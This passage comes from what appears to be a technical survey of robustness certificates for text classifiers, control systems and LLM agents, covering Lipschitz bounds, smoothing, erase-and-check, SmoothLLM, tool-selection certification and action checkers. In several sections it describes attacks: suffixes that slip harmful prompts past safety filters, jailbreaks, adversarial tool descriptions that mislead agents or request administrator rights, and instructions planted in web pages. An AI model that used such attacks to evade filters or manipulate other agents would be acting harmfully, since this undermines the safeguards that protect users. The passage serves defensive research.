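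The Levenshtein distance compares characters, but the layers of a network pass lists of vectors to each other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use a related distance, in which replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant under this distance, and the product of these constants bounds the constant of the whole network, as usual. Dividing every layer's output by its constant gives a network with a constant of at most 1. If the winning class then leads by 2.3, two edits cannot change the answer, since each lowers the lead by at most 1.

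On AG-News, a set of short news texts sorted by topic, the best of these classifiers labeled 74.80% of the texts correctly. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. The researchers checked the one-edit figure by trying every possible edit, up to 85,686 per text, and found that 62.07% of the texts were safe. The bound therefore missed more than a third of the safe texts, but it took about a hundredth of a second per text instead of 29 seconds. Two edits allow too many variants to try them all, but an attack failed on 46.47% of the texts, so the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

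These classifiers have only one convolutional layer, yet enforcing the bound made them much less accurate. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, ordinary training gave accuracies of 86% to 89%, but no reviews were certified. With the bound enforced, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, not far above the 56% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to certifying transformers. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Tokenizers are another obstacle because a one-character edit can change how they divide a word into tokens. Transformers that take single characters as input avoid the tokenizer but have performed poorly on some tasks.

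Smoothing also avoids these obstacles in text. Bell-curve noise can't be added to words, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens at random and takes a majority vote over the base classifier's predictions on the shortened texts. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT.

Randomly deleting tokens can guarantee robustness to insertions and replacements as well as deletions. Suppose two texts differ in r tokens and the method deletes each token with probability ψ. All r differing tokens are deleted with probability ψʳ, and the remaining texts are then identical if the same random deletions are made among the shared tokens. Replacing r tokens can therefore lower the winner's probability by at most 1 − ψʳ. If ψ = 0.9 and the winner has a probability of 95%, it keeps its majority after five replacements, because 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.54. After six,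 the lower bound is 0.48, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

A higher deletion rate gives a larger radius but leaves less text to classify. Long texts can spare more tokens, so AdaptDel raises the rate with length. At a rate of 90%, a 200-token text keeps 20 tokens on average. A 2,000-token text keeps the same average at 99%, and the same calculation then allows 59 replacements instead of five.

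Huang and colleagues tested the method on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 5,000 shortened copies of each text. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, it raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 2 points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10 million ways to replace one token, so each additional edit adds almost seven orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders therefore corresponds to only four or five more edits.

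The method suits topic classification and spam detection because the right answer rarely depends on a few words. It would be dangerous for the agent that reads a backup report, where a certificate for even one word replacement would guarantee the same output when "passed" changes to "failed". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

### Controllers that run for many steps

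Guarantees over thousands of steps are possible when a small neural network controls a system with known equations. Researchers usually prove them by finding a score, called a Lyapunov function, that falls at every step. It resembles Vᵤ, the score suggested earlier for an agent that forgets disturbances but remembers its instruction.

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how this works. Let x be the distance of a machine part from its target position, with a sign for the direction. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The network chooses a push of at most 1 in either direction:

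u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1), and the next x is 1.2x + u.

When x is between −1 and 1, the push is −x, so the next value is 0.2x. When x is above 1, the push stays at −1 and the next value is 1.2x − 1, which is at most 0.95x if x is no larger than 4. Negative values behave the same way. So the distance |x| shrinks by at least 5% per step from any starting point between −4 and 4. A part that starts at 4 moves to 3.8, then 3.56, then 3.27, and is within 1 of the target after eight steps.

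The proof covers a single step, but it holds for any number of steps because each one ends inside the region where the proof applies. It can also allow for outside disturbances. If they move the part by up to 0.2 at every step, x still can't leave the region, since 0.95 × 4 + 0.2 = 4.

A Lipschitz constant alone could not have shown this, because the loop has a slope of 1.2 between 1 and 4, so two nearby starting points in that range first move apart. The recursion from the earlier section would allow the gap to grow by a factor of 10⁷⁹ over 1,000 steps. The Lyapunov proof works because it compares the state with a target instead of comparing two runs.

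For a larger network, a program has to confirm the inequality at every point of the region. It can divide the region into small cells and bound the network's output in each, with relaxations like those used to bound local Lipschitz constants. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, so 100 divisions of each give 10,000 cells. Six state variables would give a trillion, although a program needs fewer if it uses larger cells where the inequality holds easily. A context of 100,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷ possible values, and there is no obvious way to group them into cells.

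The equations also have to be right. If x actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, a part at 4 moves to 4.2 and then further away, even though it should return according to the proof. Engineers can measure how a motor responds and add a safety margin. It is much harder to write an equation for how a website or a colleague will respond to an agent's message.

### What these cases have in common

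The classifiers' certificates each cover a single decision, so a long run is unlikely to have every decision certified. If each decision had an independent 99% chance of being certified, all 1,000 decisions in a run would be certified only about once in 23,000 runs. The controller avoids this problem because its proof covers every state it can reach, but such a proof is feasible only for a small, known system.

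Each guarantee also uses a fixed measure of distance suited to the threat. Invisible changes to pixels shouldn't alter the label of a photo, and a typo shouldn't alter the topic of a news story. For the machine part, distance from the target is a natural score because the controller should reduce it.

The need for a proof also determined much of the design. Lipschitz classifiers do without ordinary attention, and language models trained with enforced bounds show how large the drawbacks of this approach can be outside image classification. Smoothing is easier to add to a finished model, and later work has applied it to prompts, but the developer then has to deploy the vote over perturbed inputs, because the model on its own has no guarantee.

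Finally, the developers accept lower accuracy and many uncertified inputs. That can be reasonable when refusing an input causes little trouble. A spam filter can send uncertified messages to a person for review, and even if half of all messages need it, the filter still saves work on the other half. An agent that stopped for review at half of its steps would interrupt its user 500 times in a 1,000-step rollout.

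## Certificates for language models and agents

Most certificates for language models and agents prove a property of an unmodified model combined with a program around it, as randomized smoothing does for image classifiers. Some of these programs screen prompts, and others check or repeat an agent's individual steps.

### Detecting a harmful prompt after an addition

A safety filter classifies prompts as harmful or safe. People can sometimes get a harmful prompt past the filter by adding text to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defense called erase-and-check. If the filter recognizes the original prompt as harmful, erase-and-check is guaranteed to label it as harmful even with up to d tokens added to the end.

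The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end. If the filter labels any of these versions as harmful, the procedure labels the whole prompt as harmful. Suppose that d = 20 and someone adds 15 tokens to the end of a prompt that the filter labels as harmful. The version with 15 tokens removed is the original prompt, so the procedure labels the longer prompt as harmful too. The proof relies only on this fact, so the guarantee holds no matter how sensitive the filter is to other changes.

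The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task. With d = 20, the procedure still labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The cost depends on where the added tokens may be. For a context of 100,000 tokens, the filter would have to check the following number of versions:

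| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 2 million |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 10,000, independently each time, 2 million checks would almost certainly include a false alarm. In one of the experiments, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught over 90% of the altered prompts. This shortcut has no guarantee, because it may skip the only version the filter would flag.

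The guarantee covers added text but not replaced words. It also suits user prompts better than web pages that an agent reads, because the proof requires the text to be harmful without the addition. If someone plants a harmful instruction in a harmless page, the page is harmless without it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### SmoothLLM and the fragility of attacks

*SmoothLLM* (2023) protects the model's response instead of the filter's label. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes a share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. A classifier then decides whether most of the responses are jailbreaks, meaning that the model complied with a request it should have refused. SmoothLLM returns one response from the majority.

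The guarantee depends on an assumption about the added text. In its original form, the assumption is that the attack is k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters of the added text change. The rest of the proof calculates how often that many characters change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, an attacker added 100 of them, and the program changes 24 at random. With k = 6, at least six changes fall within the added text in 97.8% of copies, and the attack fails in all of those.

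Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero, and in one fitted curve it leveled off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed.

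In the worked example, k = 6 and ε = 0.05, so each copy resists the attack with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929. By the binomial formula, the probability that the vote comes out safe is then at least 98.6% for three copies and at least 99.998% for ten.

These figures require ε to hold for the particular attack, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from a success rate averaged over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that one attack in 20 succeeds on almost every copy and the others never do. More copies wouldn't stop that attack, so the vote would be safe for only about 95% of attacks. A new kind of attack could have a different ε. The proof also assumes that attackers can't adapt to the random changes within a single use of the defense.

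Each response requires N runs of the model, and the user receives an answer to an altered prompt. An agent would have trouble working this way, because changing a tenth of the characters would damage most file paths and commands.

### Measuring one decision

Some methods measure how often a model succeeds without assuming anything about how it responds to changes. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, apply this idea to an agent's choice of tools. In their method, LLMCert-T, a search program narrows 300 tools to 10, and the model picks one from their names and descriptions. Another language model, acting as outside publishers, offers five new tools in each of 10 rounds, designing them in response to the agent's last choice. A trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

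Yeon and colleagues use Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method to calculate an upper limit on the true success rate from 1,000 trials. The limit is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer. For example, 179 successes give a limit of about 20%.

The limits for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| What the new tools do | No new tools | 1 round | 10 rounds |
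|---|---|---|---|
| Look trustworthy but don't do the job | 81% | 50% | 20% |
| Crowd out suitable tools with near-copies | 81% | 55% | 20% |
| Ask for administrator rights | 81% | 77% | 65% |
| Carry warnings that make the model refuse | 81% | 79% | 73% |

Yeon and colleagues contrast the 20% with the success rates of four models on the original tools, which were at least 69% to 75%. But those rates are for a single choice, and an agent that succeeded 75% of the time, independently in each round, would get through 10 rounds only 6% of the time. The one-round column is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a large drop in the first two rows. In those rows, none of the five defenses they tried raised the 10-round limit above 50%. The four models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

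An upper limit on an agent's success rate can certify only that the agent is unreliable. To certify that it is reliable, a developer needs a lower limit, which the same method can provide. If the agent passes all 299 random tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%, because an agent with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The result applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests.

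### From one decision to 100

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in a rollout, each correct with probability at least 99%. The guarantee for the whole rollout depends on what the 99% means.

If every decision has at least a 99% chance of being correct whatever happened before it, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all 100 decisions are correct is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. If the 99% is only an average over many rollouts, we can only add up the failure probabilities. They come to 100 × 1% = 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Exactly one decision could go wrong in every rollout.

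For the whole rollout to get back to a 99% success rate, each decision would need to succeed about 99.99% of the time. Certifying that takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. For 1,000 decisions, the figures rise to 99.999% and about 300,000 tests.

Testing whole rollouts is a better use of the same effort. If 299 whole rollouts of 100 decisions each all succeed, the developer has tested 29,900 decisions and can be 95% confident that at least 99% of rollouts succeed. This calculation needs no assumption about how failures within a rollout are related. Yeon and colleagues do the same on a smaller scale when they count 10 rounds as one trial.

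### Guarantees for whole pipelines

A developer who tests whole rollouts must start again after replacing any part of the system. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) instead combines separate guarantees for the steps of a coding agent, such as interpreting a prompt, writing a program and checking it. The aim is to find out when a developer can replace one prompt, model or tool with another without changing the agent's final behavior.

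The developer first decides which differences matter at each stage. Two prompts might count as equivalent if they ask for the same program, and two programs if they behave the same way. A stage's defect is the largest total variation distance between the kinds of output it produces from two equivalent inputs. Priami proves that the distance at the end is at most the distance at the start plus the sum of the defects. If two prompts start 0.02 apart and each of five stages has a defect of 0.01, the probability of any final outcome can change by at most 7 percentage points.

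The defects add up instead of multiplying, as in the summed bound for long rollouts, because a stage that treats equivalent inputs alike can't increase the distance. Over 1,000 steps, defects of 0.001 per step add up to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

Whoever defines a certificate has to choose which differences matter. In one of Priami's examples, a function that returns a sorted copy of a list and a function that sorts the list itself return the same values. A certificate based on return values would allow a developer to replace the first with the second, which would break any code that still needs the original order.

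For a language model, the developer has to measure the defect. With five kinds of output and 100 pairs of inputs, Priami's theorem calls for about 1.3 million samples per input to estimate every distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Those samples cover only the tested pairs, but the defect is the largest distance over all equivalent pairs. Priami's example used six sorting programs and preset probabilities instead of a language model.

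*GenOS* also contains a simpler theorem that doesn't require measuring the model. If the agent can deliver only programs that a checker has accepted, and the checker never accepts a program that violates its specification, then every delivered program meets its specification, however the model wrote it. The model affects only how long it takes to produce an accepted program. If each attempt has at least a 30% chance of acceptance, regardless of earlier failures, the chance of having no program after 10 attempts is at most 2.8%. The condition on the checker is hard to meet, because ordinary tests can miss errors. The specification must also correctly describe what the program should do.

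### Checking each action

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the same principle to actions. The model only proposes an action. A separate program checks its preconditions, carries it out and checks the result. For example, a file may have to be inside a certain folder, belong to the user and be over 30 days old before the agent can delete it. Lean, a proof checker, verifies each step. Each step starts from the state where the last one ended, so the checked steps together prove that the whole run followed the rules.

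In a small test, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into runs of an agent based on GPT-5. The checker blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked five. The six operations that the checker let through broke none of the stated rules. Five were deletions within the permitted number, and the sixth moved a recent file, which was allowed because the rule for moving files didn't mention age. The proof therefore held in every case, and the failures came from gaps in the rules. The checker blocked none of six legitimate deletions and similar operations, but with so few cases the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 46%.

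Checking an action adds little overhead to running the agent. Koomullil also describes certificates for other parts of a pipeline, such as one that no retrieved document contradicts an answer. This certificate assumes that another model has correctly judged whether each document contradicts a claim. Koomullil roughly estimates that the most demanding combinations take 5 to 20 times the resources needed to generate an answer without certificates.

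### A million steps without an error

A checker can block bad actions, but it doesn't make the model more likely to propose good ones. Running each step several times and taking a vote on the results can do that. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

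They split the task into single moves and used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for each sample. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The context therefore never grew and included no record of earlier mistakes. For every move, the program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of all others.

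To see why this reduces errors, suppose each answer is correct with probability p. In the worst case, all incorrect answers are the same, and that answer has probability q = 1 − p.

1. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏqʷ.
2. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability of the sequence is pʷqʷ⁺ᵏ.
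3. The original sequence is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. Since every winning sequence has such a counterpart, the correct answer is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one.

The probability of a wrong decision is therefore

1/(1 + (p/q)ᵏ).

If 1% of answers are wrong, p/q is 99, and each extra vote of required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead k | Error per step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
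|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1% | 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 0.01% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 98.9% |

With a required lead of k = 4 votes, the program needs about 4.1 answers per step on average. Raising k by one is enough for a task about 99 times as long, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length.

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 in the actual run. About 1 in 1,000 answers of normal length was wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success, and the run finished without an error.

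The method needs small steps with definite answers. If the model had to write 1,000 moves at once, with a 1% error rate per move, only 0.004% of its answers would be completely correct. A program must also be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle and harder for an email. In an agent, the votes would have to be on proposed actions, so that the agent carries out only the winning action.

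Voting also fails if the samples share an error. Suppose that on one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer then wins the vote 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% of the time with k = 10. One such step among a million is enough to make the task fail, even if the average accuracy per step is high.

Meyerson and colleagues saw some signs of shared errors. The first two answers were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. They reduced the problem by discarding answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Ordinary tasks could have more shared errors, since two agents using the same model usually failed together in the earlier experiment with 18,000 handed-over tasks.

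The model also had less to decide than most agents do, because the researchers supplied a strategy that solves the puzzle and the model only had to follow it. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that splits up tasks by itself.

### Why none of these needs a Lipschitz constant

All of these methods would work even with a transformer whose Lipschitz bound is 10²⁶⁴. A Lipschitz certificate runs the model on one input and infers how it would behave on nearby inputs. Erase-and-check instead runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt it receives, which include the original prompt. LLMCert-T and voting draw many samples, and a checker examines each proposed action after the model produces it. Some recent guarantees, such as the one in Baheri and Wei's *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026), bound the outcomes reachable in the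 environment for any model, so they don't depend on the model's smoothness.

Koomullil uses something like a Lipschitz constant for each stage of a pipeline rather than for the network. Each stage has a gain, which is the most it can multiply a small difference in its input, and a margin, which is how far its input can change without changing its decision. If the first stage has a gain of 2 and the second a margin of 0.1, the first stage's input can change by less than 0.05 without changing either decision, as long as the change is also within the first stage's margin. A stage that makes a discrete choice has a gain of zero within its margin, because its output stays the same.

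Koomullil needs no constant for the stage that turns text into an embedding. The method instead lists rewordings of the text and measures how far each one moves the embedding, so the result covers only those rewordings. These distances can separate harmless edits from harmful ones only if edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve it. Of 209 short questions, this was true of only 30% with one embedding model and 20% with another. Of 64 longer paragraphs, it was true of all 64 with the first model and 63 with the second.

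A developer who replaces or fine-tunes the model has to remeasure the success rates from LLMCert-T, the defects in *GenOS* and the value of p in the voting formula, because they all belong to one version of the model. A checker's guarantee carries over to the new model. The checker may reject more of the new model's proposals, but the model still can't carry out an action that breaks the rules as written.
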